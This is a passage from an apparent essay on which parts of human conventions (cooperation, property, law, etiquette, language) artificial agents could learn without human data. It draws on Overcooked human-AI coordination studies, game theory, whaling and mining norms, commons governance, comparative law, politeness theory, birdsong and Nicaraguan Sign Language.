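Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, found considerable support for it. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and kept three versions of each, from the start, middle and end of training. They then trained a new agent to work with all of these partners, a method they called fictitious co-play. In games with 114 people, it scored higher than self-play agents and higher than an agent trained with an imitation of people. The participants also preferred it as a partner. (The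 imitation had little to learn from, since the researchers had recorded only five games between people in each kitchen and used half of that data to train it.)

Partners with different conventions accounted for only part of the benefit. Removing the untrained and half-trained partners from its training cut the new agent's deliveries with a program imitating people from 10.6 a game to 4.7. Much of what it had learned was therefore how to work with someone slow or clumsy, a skill it would not have learned from expert copies of itself.

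I don't think this result is a counterexample to the thesis, though it looks like one. The fictitious co-play agent doesn't know in advance which way its human partner will walk round the kitchen, but it has met partners who go either way, so it can watch and adjust. It still gets the missing information from a person, during the game rather than before it. A closed simulation can therefore prepare an agent to pick up a convention quickly, even though it can't reveal which convention people use.

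An agent can learn its partner's conventions during a task only if it has enough time to see what the partner is doing and its early mistakes do little harm. Bumping into another cook wastes a second, but a driver who learns a traffic rule by colliding with someone has already had the accident the rule is meant to prevent.

The simulated partners also have to cover the range of what people might do. Strouse and colleagues warn that more complex games might need an unrealistically large number of partners. In the game with three landmarks, 32 partners with random codes would include a given group's code less than half a percent of the time. So the agent would have to learn a general way of working out unfamiliar codes, and working out a language such as English would take far more than a few seconds of play.

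Cooperation also depends on people pursuing the same goals as the simulated partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. A fictitious co-play agent had trained only with partners that pursued the most profitable recipe. It added onions to the tomatoes, which made the soup worthless. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a known reward and may produce poor partners if people approach the task differently.

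### Where the kitchens stand in 2026

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) refined the choice of training partners by selecting ones with different conventions. It tested the resulting agent, CoMeDi, with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, CoMeDi was the only one of four agents to score higher with people than an expert human partner did.

The cooking game Overcooked remains the standard test, and researchers use it with both real people and programs that imitate them, as in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026). *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 700 papers have used the game to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners, but that almost all train and test agents in the same kitchens.

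Carroll and colleagues speculated that an agent trained in many different kitchens might have to learn more general ways of coordinating. Zhang and colleagues report that a team led by Jha has since confirmed this by using self-play across many kitchens to produce agents that work well with people. But agents trained this way still formed conventions in a simpler game, where two agents have to meet at one of two goals. They did well with familiar partners in new layouts but much worse with unfamiliar partners.

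Zhang and colleagues therefore varied both the partners and the kitchens. They trained a set of partners across many randomly generated kitchens, then trained a new agent with those partners across many kitchens. The new agent also had to predict what would happen next, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner's moves. Seventy-three people then played with this agent and five others in two kitchens. The new agent had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the others had trained specifically for them. The new agent still scored highest, and participants rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating.

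The best result in the study came from an agent trained with no human data. The agents it was compared with had not trained on human play either, so the experiment does not show whether human data would have improved the result. The game also rewards both cooks equally for every soup, so neither has a reason to cheat, and they need no rule about who owns the onions.

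## Which parts of property, law and etiquette would any society need?

The two cooks in Overcooked earn the same reward for every soup, so it never matters which of them owns the onions. Ownership starts to matter once people earn separate rewards. The thesis gives particular property rules, legal forms and manners as examples of what people have to inherit. But some kind of property, law or politeness might still belong to the functional core.

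### When the owner keeps it

Biologists model disputes over territory with the Hawk-Dove game. Suppose two animals meet at a feeding site worth 4 points. Two Doves share it and get 2 each. A Hawk drives off a Dove and takes all 4. Two Hawks fight, and each has an even chance of winning 4 or losing 10 through injury, for an average of −3.

Neither type can take over. A lone Hawk among Doves gets 4 from every contest, so Hawks spread. A lone Dove among Hawks gets 0, which is better than the −3 that Hawks average against each other, so Doves spread too. If a fraction p of the population are Hawks, a Hawk averages −3p + 4(1 − p) and a Dove averages 2(1 − p). These are equal when p is 0.4, and both types then average 1.2 per contest. In general, according to *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities*, the stable share of Hawks is the value of the prize divided by the loss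 from injury. If nobody fought, the average would be 2. The difference of 0.8 comes from injuries in the 16 percent of contests where two Hawks meet.

Usually, though, one animal reached the site first, and both can see which one did. They could then follow the rule "the owner keeps it", fighting for the site if they were there first and giving way if they weren't. Each animal is the owner in half its contests, so it gets 4 half the time and 0 otherwise. The table compares this with what an animal following a different rule would get in the same population.

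| Stranger's strategy | As owner | As newcomer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner keeps it | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Always Hawk | 4 | −3 | 0.5 |
| Always Dove | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The newcomer takes it | 2 | −3 | −0.5 |

No invading strategy does better than the residents' strategy, so the rule is stable. But every number in the table stays the same if "owner" and "newcomer" are swapped. A population in which newcomers always take the site also averages 2 and keeps out Hawks and Doves. In this simple model, respect for ownership is as arbitrary as driving on the left.

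Yet *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* points out that the reverse rule is almost nonexistent in nature. The paper lists differences between owners and newcomers that theorists have used to explain this, such as how much each values the site. Suppose the site is worth 4 to an owner who knows where the food is, but only 3 to a newcomer. Both rules remain stable, but "the owner keeps it" now averages 2 and the reverse rule only 1.5. The owner's rule is worth following once 45 percent of the others follow it. As with the right-handed carters, an advantage this small can decide which rule a population follows in the long run. If the site is worth more than 10 to its owner, perhaps because it holds a nest, the reverse rule is no longer stable, because an owner then does better on average by fighting than by leaving, even against a newcomer who is certain to fight back.

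Repeated contests also count against the newcomer's rule. Whoever takes a site becomes its owner and must surrender it to the next arrival, so nobody stays long enough to raise young or plant anything. The simple model also assumes that everyone knows who the owner is, and *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* examines this assumption. If two animals both believe they arrived first, the owner's rule will lead them to fight.

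*Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which people played the game. Possession led them to coordinate on the owner's rule and never on its opposite, and they coordinated best when the possessors had earned their position. But the players had lived with property all their lives, so the experiment is weaker evidence about learning from scratch than the payoff calculation.

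The game also assumes that the owner is whoever got there first, but in many human societies it is someone else. *The continuing evolution of ownership* distinguishes four arrangements. People who gather food often keep what they find, but hunters of large game pass the meat to others in the group. In hierarchical societies, goods go to people of higher status. Under a system of legal title, they go to whoever holds the title. An agent that had learned to respect ownership would still not know who counts as the owner.

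### Who owns a whale?

Whalers all agreed that a whale should go to whoever captured it, but they still had to decide what counted as capture. One ship might harpoon a whale that then broke free, and another ship might kill it the next day. In *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, Ellickson (1989) studied how whalers handled such cases. He focused mainly on whaling between 1750 and 1870, when a whale could be worth more than an American family earned in three years.

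Ellickson hypothesises that close-knit groups tend to develop norms that minimise the sum of the resources spent settling disputes and the gains people miss because a rule gives them bad incentives. Although whalers sailed every ocean, they were close-knit because they came from a few small ports and their captains regularly visited one another at sea, so a captain who cheated could expect gossip at home.

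Some simple rules do badly by this measure. If a whale belonged to whichever ship held it at the moment, a crew could wait for others to do the dangerous work, then attach a stronger line and pull the carcass away. If it belonged to the first ship to lower a boat, crews would launch too early. If it belonged to the first ship with a reasonable prospect of capture, crews would argue about what was reasonable. Ellickson found no evidence that any fishery used these rules, apart from one poorly documented report that Arctic whalers deferred to the first boat in the water.

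British whalers off Greenland used a rule called "fast-fish, loose-fish". A whale belonged to a boat as long as a line connected them, and anyone could take it if it broke free. This worked well for right whales, which are slow and fairly docile. Many American whalers followed "iron holds the whale", which let the first crew to harpoon a whale keep its claim without a line, provided it stayed in pursuit. This rule is harder to apply, but Ellickson thinks it suited sperm whales, which swim faster, fight harder and travel in schools. Around the Galápagos, a crew that slowed a whale by attaching a float to it split the carcass equally with the crew that took it. On Cape Cod, where killed finback whales sank and washed ashore days later, the killer kept the whale but paid a small reward to whoever found it.

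Ellickson admits that such explanations are easy to find afterwards. An analyst with this hypothesis might not have predicted which rule a fishery would adopt, but could have named many that it wouldn't. This is close to what the thesis implies, which is that the problem rules out most of the candidate rules and something else determines which of the rest is adopted.

*Fast-Fish, Loose-Fish*, a study of whaling law, disputes Ellickson's account of the American rule that "iron holds the whale". It says American whalers already followed the rule when they hunted bowheads and right whales in the North Atlantic, and took it with them to the sperm whale grounds. If so, the rule's usefulness for hunting sperm whales doesn't explain where it came from.

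Students in a laboratory have also faced the whalers' problem. In *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property*, Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues (2012) had them hunt white circles on a screen, first in pairs and then in groups of six. A whole circle was worth a dollar. If two players pulled in the same one, each got 25 cents and the other 50 cents was lost. Players could chat between rounds. They could also pay double for a harpoon that coloured the circle, which would let them claim it later if it escaped.

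Only three of the first twelve groups clearly established order, and all three had the slow prey modelled on right whales. In each, someone suggested leaving a circle to whoever was already attached to it. One player's version was "first tag first serve!" None of the six groups with faster prey did as well. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, these groups used the cheap, unmarked harpoons more than the coloured ones.

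Wilson and colleagues then ran six more sessions with twelve players each. They watched how often each pair attacked a circle that someone had already caught, and put the most restrained pairs together without telling them. These "civil" groups threw about 9 wasteful harpoons over six rounds, compared with 29 in groups of the other pairs. Five of the six civil groups mainly followed fast-fish, loose-fish. When the researchers switched to faster prey, the civil groups did not take up "iron holds the whale" in the remaining 13 rounds, and wasteful attacks increased.

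This result casts some doubt on Step 2 of the thesis, which holds that agents can find the functional core unaided. The players could talk, already knew how to take turns and lost money every time they fought over a circle, yet most groups failed until someone selected their members. Real whalers had years to learn and could avoid bad partners, so the experiment may understate what people manage outside a laboratory. But a closed simulation might also need to let agents choose their partners.

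### Small claims in the gold fields

The California gold rush was an unusually good natural experiment because miners had no legal rules for acquiring mining rights. In February 1848 the military governor abolished the Mexican rules without replacing them. Umbeck (1977), in *The California Gold Rush*, used the episode to test an economic theory of property, which predicts that people will agree on rights only when the land is valuable enough to justify the effort and resources needed to negotiate and enforce them.

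That predicts when rights will appear, but not which rights. Umbeck later collected more than two hundred mining codes and concluded that the rules gave miners what they would have won by fighting. Zerbe and Anderson (2001), in *Culture and Fairness in the Development of Institutions*, thought this left out culture. They argued that miners agreed on rules because they already shared ideas such as equality, respect for property and rewards in proportion to work, and that these ideas made some of the many possible solutions stand out.

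McDowell (2012), in *Gold Rushes Are All the Same*, compared California with later gold rushes and instead attributed their similar rules to geology. Gold near the surface attracts more people than anyone can keep out, and they need only simple tools to dig it up. The early California claims were small, about 10 to 15 feet on each side, and a miner kept one only by working it. If he stayed away too long, anybody without a claim could take it. Gold miners in Brazil in the 1980s had similar rules, with claims about five metres square for people without machinery. In Benin in the 1990s, the right to a mine shaft also lasted only as long as its holder used it. At Mt. Kare in Papua New Guinea, where thousands of people arrived within months of a discovery, miners worked in holes six to ten feet square. Few of these later miners can have known anything about California, so they probably did not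 copy its rules.

These miners combined the two rules from the Hawk-Dove game. An owner kept his claim while he worked it, and a newcomer could take it once the owner stopped. This combination may partly reconcile two descriptions of the camps. McDowell found hardly any fighting over claims among Americans, although they used force to drive out other ethnic groups. *Order Without Law* emphasises chronic insecurity and litigation, and observes that the mining codes gave as much attention to the rights of claim-jumpers as to those of claim holders. Under the miners' rule, someone who jumped an idle claim was within his rights. McDowell also traces much of the litigation to large river projects, which had less uniform rules.

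The details varied much more. Some California codes allowed three days' absence and others five or more. The Americans held meetings and wrote their rules down, but the Brazilians didn't. In Brazil the discoverer of a new site usually collected about 10 percent of the other miners' earnings, until so many had arrived that they stopped paying. When a miner in Benin struck gold in an abandoned shaft, arbitrators generally let him keep it but might ask him to compensate the person who had dug there first, whereas those who settled disputes in California never compromised between the two sides.

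A simulation of crowds digging for gold could plausibly produce small claims held only while they are worked, but there is no particular reason it would produce a five-day limit. Even the general pattern may depend on conditions that a programmer could overlook, such as the absence of an armed ruler who controls the site. McDowell notes that gold mining was a royal monopoly in ancient Egypt, and that researchers have studied very few of the past century's gold rushes.

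### What lasting commons have in common

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied another kind of property, which a community holds jointly. She and her colleagues examined hundreds of case studies of fisheries, irrigation systems and other shared resources, looking for the rules that made some of them succeed. They found 27 types of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could take, when and where, but none was associated with success everywhere. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom therefore proposed eight broader design principles.

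In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) tested these design principles against 77 cases from later research. They split three of the principles into two parts each, then counted how often successful and failed communities met each condition. The total number of cases varies by condition because many case studies didn't cover every principle.

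| Condition | Successes that met it | Failures that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Clear boundaries of the resource itself | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Somebody monitors use and conditions | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
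| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Penalties that start small and increase | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| Government lets users make their own rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Smaller groups organised within larger ones | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

The contrast is very large for monitors who answer to the users and fairly small for the last two conditions. None of these comparisons establishes causation. In one Indian study that Cox and colleagues cite, villages with guards had worse forests, apparently because villagers hired guards when a forest was already in poor condition.

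Critics also question whether the principles hold everywhere. Herders in the Sahel share overlapping zones and negotiate access as they need it, so clear boundaries might hurt them. In a district of Zimbabwe, villagers preferred long discussion to penalties, and one of the most successful villages also had a notably cheerful social life. Sanctions may matter less where people depend on one another in many other ways.

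Real communities also punish more gently than the two households on the pond, who stopped cooperating forever after a single offence. Ostrom's group found no case of users relying on the threat to do this. When someone breaks a rule by mistake, a small fine does much less harm than a permanent end to cooperation.

The third condition in the table, that rules fit local conditions, complicates the division between core and content, because two villages may have different rules for good reasons. In some Peruvian irrigation systems, farmers normally receive water according to the needs of their fields, but in a drought each household gets enough to survive. An observer who saw only the drought rule might take it for an arbitrary local tradition. Agents in a closed simulation might reach a similar rule if it included droughts. A rule isn't necessarily arbitrary just because the next valley has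 a different one, and some rules have purposes that even the people who follow them can't explain.

### Money among learning agents

Money is a form of property that people accept mainly because others will accept it from them. Suppose a baker wants nails, a fisherman wants bread and a smith wants fish. No two of them can swap directly and both get what they want. But the fisherman can use nails as a medium of exchange, taking nails he doesn't need from the smith in return for fish, then trading them to the baker for bread.

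Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent (1990), in *Money as a Medium of Exchange in an Economy*, simulated trade of this kind with learning agents. Earlier economists had worked out the equilibria by assuming that traders were fully rational and knew who held which goods. The new model did not assume this, as QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents* explains. Its agents had simple rules about when to trade and when to consume, and they strengthened the rules that had worked well. Even when agents began with random rules, most economies settled into a stable equilibrium. Where more than one equilibrium was possible, the agents chose goods that were cheap to store as their money.

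This supports Step 2 better than the whaling experiment does, because the agents had no human examples and needed no selection. It also shows that a simulation can sometimes predict which good becomes money, because nails last longer than fish. However, the designers had built a world where agents already exchanged goods and didn't steal them. Paper money is less predictable, because two kinds of banknote cost the same to store, and a shopkeeper deciding which to accept needs to know what the customers and the government accept.

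### Do legal systems reach the same results?

Scholars of comparative law have an old disagreement much like the one about learning from scratch. Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz, in *An Introduction to Comparative Law*, recommended comparing legal systems by the problems they solve. They presumed that developed systems reach similar practical results, often by very different means. For example, most systems need to distinguish a serious promise from a careless one. In England, a promise to give somebody £10,000 for nothing in return is generally binding only if the promisor makes it in a deed, a formal document. In Germany, a notary has to record it. Zweigert and Kötz made an exception for areas shaped by strong moral views, especially family law and inheritance.

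Alan Watson argued in *Legal Transplants* (1974) that most legal change happens when lawyers copy rules they know and respect from other legal systems, and that societies can live for centuries with rules that suit them poorly. Turkey, for example, adopted a version of the Swiss Civil Code in 1926 under a justice minister who had studied law in Switzerland. If Watson is right, a country's law depends much less on its needs than on what its lawyers have read.

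Pierre Legrand objected to both views. In *The Impossibility of "Legal Transplants"* (1997), he argued that a rule is more than its words, because judges and citizens interpret it through their own culture. A country that adopts a foreign rule can copy its text but not the meaning it had where it came from. Legrand also thought comparative lawyers who start by presuming similarity will overlook the most important differences.

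The trust is a good test of all three. In an English trust, a trustee owns and manages property for someone else's benefit. The trust grew out of a medieval practice in which landowners transferred land to friends who promised to hold it for the owner's family. This helped landowners avoid feudal dues and choose who would benefit after their death. The ordinary courts recognised only the friend as owner, but the Chancellor made the friend keep the promise. As a result, English lawyers came to speak of two kinds of ownership, legal and equitable, in the same piece of land.

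Countries that never had a Chancellor have needed something similar. Henry Hansmann and Ugo Mattei argued in 1998 that the most important thing trust law adds to ordinary contracts is protection from the trustee's creditors. If a trustee goes bankrupt, the creditors can't take the property the trustee manages for others. Two people can't easily arrange this by private agreement, because the creditors never signed it. Quebec's civil code gives the same protection by treating the trust property as a separate fund that nobody owns. The division between legal and equitable ownership is therefore arbitrary content, but keeping the trustee's own property separate from the trust's looks like part of the core.

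So far this favours Zweigert and Kötz, but Watson can point out that countries with no history of English courts have often deliberately borrowed the trust. Japan passed a trust law in 1922 and China did so in 2001. Legrand can reply that the borrowed versions differ. France introduced a relative of the trust, the *fiducie*, in 2007, but forbids its use for making gifts, one of the main uses English families make of trusts. In the wording of the Chinese law, the person who sets up a trust "entrusts" property to the trustee, and lawyers have argued about whether this transfers ownership.

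These claims conflict less when applied to different levels of detail. Agents who lend, manage property and go bankrupt have reason to invent a protected fund. Whether they would also let parents use it to control their grandchildren's inheritance depends on what they think family members owe one another. Zweigert and Kötz exempted this area from their presumption. Legrand's objection is most serious for anyone who hopes to supply the missing details by giving an agent the statute, because the agent would also need to learn how judges apply it.

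### Half the crop

Lawyers might follow tradition because nobody forces them to be efficient. Custom should matter less in a competitive market, where people can take their business elsewhere. Peyton Young and Mary Burke tested this in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts* (2001), a study of farm leases in Illinois.

Under a crop-share lease, a tenant farms the land and gives the owner a fixed share of the harvest. Suppose one field yields 200 bushels an acre and another yields 150 for the same work. With an equal split, the tenant earns 100 bushels an acre on the better field and 75 on the worse one. If tenants compete for land, the owner of the better field should be able to demand a larger share, since a tenant who kept 37.5 percent of that field's harvest would still earn 75 bushels an acre. Because soil quality varies continuously from farm to farm, economic theory predicts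 a wide range of shares.

Young and Burke instead found that the tenant's share in nearly all the leases was one half, three fifths or two thirds. Equal shares were usual in the north of the state, and tenants generally kept more in the south. The soil is better on average in the north, so the regional difference has an economic basis. But within each region, owners of good and poor land tended to use the same split, so tenants on good land earned more.

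A learner with a soil map could have predicted that northern landlords would get a larger share. It probably could also have guessed that people would use simple fractions, because these are easy to remember and hard to argue about. It couldn't have worked out from the map where farmers would switch from one fraction to another, because competition had narrowed the possible shares but still left room for custom.

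### How polite is polite enough?

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson claimed in *Politeness* (1987) that people everywhere use the same basic strategies to be polite, which would mean that etiquette is not entirely arbitrary. Their main evidence came from English, Tamil in southern India, and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico. They assumed that every competent adult wants to have the approval of others (positive face) and to act without interference (negative face). Many ordinary acts threaten one or the other. For example, a request interferes with what the listener was doing, and a criticism withholds approval.

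Brown and Levinson proposed that the seriousness of such an act is

W = D + P + R,

where D is the social distance between the two people, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how great an imposition the act is in their culture. Suppose each ranges from 1 to 5. Borrowing a friend's pen might score 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and borrowing a new manager's car 4 + 4 + 5 = 13. As the total rises, speakers move from asking bluntly to emphasising friendship, then to apologising and offering the listener a way out, then to hinting. If the total is high enough, they don't ask.

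Some parts of property, law and etiquette could plausibly emerge among agents without human records. Agents with plans lose something when others interrupt them, and agents who need willing help have reason to care what others think of them. If a helper can refuse next time, the agent it helped has reason to treat a large favour differently from a small one.

Critics doubt that these two wants are the right starting point. Yoshiko Matsumoto (1988, 1989) argued that Japanese politeness depends more on recognising one's place in relation to others than on protecting individual freedom. A Japanese speaker has to choose a verb form that suits the listener even when remarking that today is Saturday, which imposes on nobody. Yueguo Gu (1990) described how a Chinese host may repeat an invitation several times while the guest politely declines. Brown and Levinson's account implies that this pressure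 threatens the guest's freedom, but both people may regard it as warmth. Anna Wierzbicka had earlier pointed out that a Polish host may cordially offer a guest a seat with a plain imperative, which can sound rude from an English host.

Defenders can handle some of these cases by adjusting the values of D, P and R. If a Chinese guest doesn't experience a repeated invitation as an imposition, R is low and the host has no need to hold back. But the more freely a theorist can choose these values after seeing how people behave, the less the formula predicts. Matsumoto's example is harder to explain this way, because the speaker has to mark the relationship even when R is zero. A weaker claim seems to survive these cases, which is that people everywhere have ways to show regard for one another and adjust them to the relationship and the occasion.

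That leaves a great deal to local habit. A newcomer has to learn which requests count as large, whether age outranks wealth, how many times to refuse a second helping, and which gestures express respect. Men traditionally show respect by taking their hats off in a church and covering their heads in a synagogue, so a newcomer who knew only that both congregations value respect would not know whether to wear a hat.

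## What happens when a culture has to start again?

A newcomer to a church or synagogue can learn about hats from the people already there. Occasionally, by accident or because a researcher arranges it, a group has nobody to learn from and must build a shared practice again. The thesis predicts that such a group will recover the functional core of the practice but end up with different arbitrary content.

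### A song founded by a bird that had never heard one

Male zebra finches learn to sing by copying adult males. A normal song is a series of short syllables repeated in a fixed order. A male that grows up without hearing any song still sings, but his syllables often drag on or stutter, and his rhythm is irregular.

In *De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch* (2009), Fehér, Wang and colleagues used such isolated males as tutors. They put 13 young males, one at a time, in a soundproof box with an isolate. Some of these pupils later tutored others, and the researchers continued the chains for up to five generations.

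The first pupils copied their tutors' syllables and invented none of their own, but they corrected the strangest features. One pupil shortened his tutor's 367-millisecond syllable to 243 milliseconds. When a single syllable dominated a tutor's song, it made up only 20 to 30 percent of his pupils' songs. These pupils closed about 59 percent of the gap in how notes sounded between the average isolate and the average normal bird, and later generations closed 75 percent. They closed less of the gap in rhythm, 31 percent at first and 44 percent in later generations. A small colony founded by one isolated male and three females developed in much the same way.

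The pupils preserved differences between short syllables better than differences between long ones. When two tutors' syllables were both shorter than 230 milliseconds, about 97 percent of the difference in length survived in the pupils' copies. For longer syllables, only 56 percent survived. If these rates held in each generation, 89 percent of the difference between short syllables would remain after four generations, but only 10 percent of the difference between longer ones. Copying therefore preserves some of the founder's accidents and erases others. Someone who knew zebra finches well could have predicted the limits that the song would return to, but would have had to hear the founder to know which syllables it would contain.

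The normal song is a type of song with many variants. Tchernichovski, Eisenberg-Edidin and Jarvis (2021), in *Balanced imitation sustains song culture in zebra finches*, note that songs vary greatly within a colony but only mildly between colonies.

A later experiment suggests that the limits come from the birds themselves. Fehér, Ljubičić and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical learning in songbirds*, gave each of 12 isolated young finches a key that played back songs it had just sung. These birds developed distinct types of syllable as quickly as birds trained on a normal adult song. Their brothers, isolated without playback, took longer and never reached the same level. This is about as close as an animal comes to self-play, since each bird could learn only from its own recent singing.

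*Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird* describes an effort to teach young regent honeyeaters in a zoo population the typical song of the Blue Mountains in Australia. At the start, only two males in the population sang it, both from the wild. No young bird learned it in the first year, when some heard recordings and others shared a tutor with a large group. After the researchers improved the tutoring, 32 males, or 42 percent of those in the zoo population, learned it. The zoo birds had been singing all along, but they regained this particular song only from birds that already knew it.

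### A language without older speakers

Before the 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another and no shared sign language. Many used home signs, gestures that a deaf child and its hearing family work out between them. In 1977 an expanded school for special education opened in Managua with about 50 deaf pupils, and by 1981 it and a new vocational school had more than 200. The teachers used Spanish, with little success, but the children began signing to one another. Coppola (2020) explains in *Sociolinguistic sketch* that they had no older signers to learn from. Later pupils learned from earlier ones, and their signing became Nicaraguan Sign Language.

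In *Children creating core properties of language*, Senghas, Kita and Özyürek (2004) studied how the grammar of Nicaraguan Sign Language developed. They asked 30 deaf signers to retell a cartoon containing events such as rolling down a hill. They also filmed the gestures of ten hearing people telling the same story in Spanish. A single hand movement can show the rolling and the descent together, as they happen. Languages usually express the two separately, as English does with the words "rolling" and "down". The table gives the average share of descriptions that used each method, and some descriptions used both.

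| Group | Rolling and descent in one movement | Separate signs in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing people's gestures | 100% | 0% |
| Signers who joined before 1984 | 73% | 27% |
| Signers who joined from 1984 to 1993 | 32% | 78% |
| Signers who joined after 1993 | 38% | 73% |

Separate signs show an event less clearly, because "roll, descend" could describe one event or two. But signers can recombine them to describe things they have never seen. Some signers also removed the ambiguity by repeating the first sign, as in "roll descend roll", a pattern that never appeared in the hearing people's gestures. The children had arrived at a kind of rule found in languages everywhere, although they had no usable example of it around them.

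As with the finches, it took more than one generation. The earliest signers never fully adopted the later changes, even though they kept talking with younger signers. *Children Creating Language* (2001) likewise traced the systematic use of space in the language's grammar to the youngest children.

The vocabulary is less independent of hearing people's gestures than the grammar is. Coppola (2020), in *Gestures, homesign, sign language*, asked 11 hearing Nicaraguans who knew no sign language to gesture 65 meanings. For 60 of them, at least one person produced exactly the form that signers use. The share is probably lower across the whole language, because the list deliberately included meanings with familiar gestures. But the children clearly took many gestures from the hearing people around them and altered them. Hearing people trace a vein on the arm to mean any blood relative, but in the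 sign language this means only a brother or sister. The sign for "stingy" is a closed fist on a bent arm, which makes little sense to anyone who hasn't seen Nicaraguans tap an elbow to describe a person who can't reach into his pocket.

Some features are hard to assign to either the core or the arbitrary content. In *From Seed to System*, Kocab, Senghas and Pyers (2022) counted the facial and body movements that accompany questions such as "where?" and "who?". Hearing people furrowed their brows 11 times per 100 questions and tilted their heads 32 times. Among signers, the furrow rose from 26 per 100 questions in the first group to 60 in the second and 85 in the third. Neither how often hearing people used a movement nor how long they held it predicted which one signers would come to favor. Yet many unrelated sign languages also mark questions with a furrowed brow, so someone might have predicted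 the furrow from those languages, whereas Nicaraguan gestures alone would have suggested the head tilt.

*Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil* (Almeida‐Silva, Nitschke and colleagues, 2025) describes a case similar to Nicaragua's. Cena is a sign language from a village of 900 people, 34 of whom were born deaf. It began with a deaf child born in 1932, and its signers first encountered Brazil's national sign language in 1998. Cena also combines signs into compounds and complex sentences. Its signs are fairly uniform across the village. In Al-Sayyid, a Bedouin community in Israel with a similar history, different families often have different signs for the same thing. Almeida‐Silva and colleagues suggest that the Brazilian village has too few deaf people in each family for separate versions to become established.

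### Kings on both sides of an ocean

No one can restart a whole civilisation on purpose, but the first settlement of the Americas was something like a restart. The ancestors of Native Americans left Asia before anyone there farmed or lived in a city. According to *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, people later began farming independently in about a dozen regions of the Old and New Worlds, and cities followed in rather similar ways in many parts of both.

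The archaeologist Bruce Trigger compared seven societies in *Understanding Early Civilizations* (2003): Egypt, southern Mesopotamia, Shang China, the Aztecs and their neighbours, the Maya, the Inka and the Yoruba of West Africa. All seven had kings, social classes, officials, and taxes in goods or labour that supported the people at the top. All made offerings to gods on whom they thought the world depended. But their art styles and their ideas of how an admirable person should live had little in common.

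Money falls somewhere in between. Mesopotamians paid in silver and barley, and Aztecs in cacao beans and cotton cloth, so money arose twice in different forms. But the Inka ran an empire of millions of people largely without money, relying on labour service and state storehouses. An institution that seems essential to a trader may be unnecessary in a society that distributes goods by command.

Peter Turchin and colleagues looked for such patterns statistically in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (2018). They used Seshat, a databank of standardized records on past societies. The study covered 414 societies from 30 regions and combined 51 variables into nine characteristics, including population, levels of hierarchy, infrastructure, writing and money. A single dimension accounted for about three quarters of the variation, meaning that societies that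 scored high on one characteristic tended to score high on the rest. Someone who knew a state's size could therefore make a reasonable guess about its bureaucracy.

This supports the idea that large states have a functional core, but partly because of what the researchers measured. They recorded how many levels of officials a state had and whether it had writing, but not what the officials wore or what the script looked like. Data on scripts and court dress would have shown far less agreement among states.

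A second problem is that evidence about early societies is patchy, so coders have to decide how to record gaps. Turchin and several of his co-authors on the complexity study also helped write a 2019 paper that used Seshat to study the origins of moralising gods. The team withdrew it after critics showed that its main result depended on treating missing evidence as evidence of absence. That error was in a different study, but the same kind of decision arises throughout the databank. The findings also depend on the method of analysis. Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, applied a clustering method to 271 societies from a revised version of the data and found two clearly separate types, whereas Turchin and colleagues had emphasised a single scale. Later studies provide little outside check. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical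 and theoretical work on history, counts eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which use Seshat.

An older worry is that societies borrow institutions from one another. When the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a statistical comparison of marriage customs in 1888, Francis Galton asked how many of the societies had simply copied one another. Successive Egyptian dynasties are not fresh starts, and neighbouring states may have the same offices because one conquered the other. Trigger's seven cases include fewer than seven independent ones, since the Aztecs and Maya shared a calendar and much else. Comparing the Americas with Eurasia largely avoids the problem but leaves very few cases. Two or three independent inventions of kingship are good evidence that farming societies readily produce kings, but weak evidence that every farming society must.

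### Shipwrecks

Castaways seem to offer many more restarts. Nicholas Christakis, a doctor and sociologist, describes them in Quillette's *So This Is the (Real) Tale of Our Castaways* (2019). Out of more than 9,000 wrecks from the age of European exploration, he found 20 in which at least 19 people survived on land for two months or more. Murder was not typical, and the groups that did best generally had friendships, cooperation and a leader who was not brutal.

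Christakis argues that people everywhere tend to build societies with certain features, which he calls the social suite. According to the Penn Gazette, these include friendship, cooperation, mild hierarchy, teaching and a preference for one's own group, and he considers them biological.

The wrecks of the Grafton and the Invercauld roughly resemble a controlled experiment. Both ships struck the same island in the Auckland Islands, south of New Zealand, within four months of each other in 1864, and neither group knew about the other, as WGBH's *Our Compulsion to Be Good* (2019) recounts. All five men from the Grafton survived, and one of them, François Raynal, wrote that they had lived "in peace and harmony", according to ExplorersWeb's *Two Groups of Castaways Marooned on the Same Island*. Of the 19 men from the Invercauld who reached the shore, only three lived to be rescued. Cooperation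 may not explain the whole difference, because the Grafton's crew could salvage tools and materials from their ship, while the Invercauld broke up and left its men with almost nothing.

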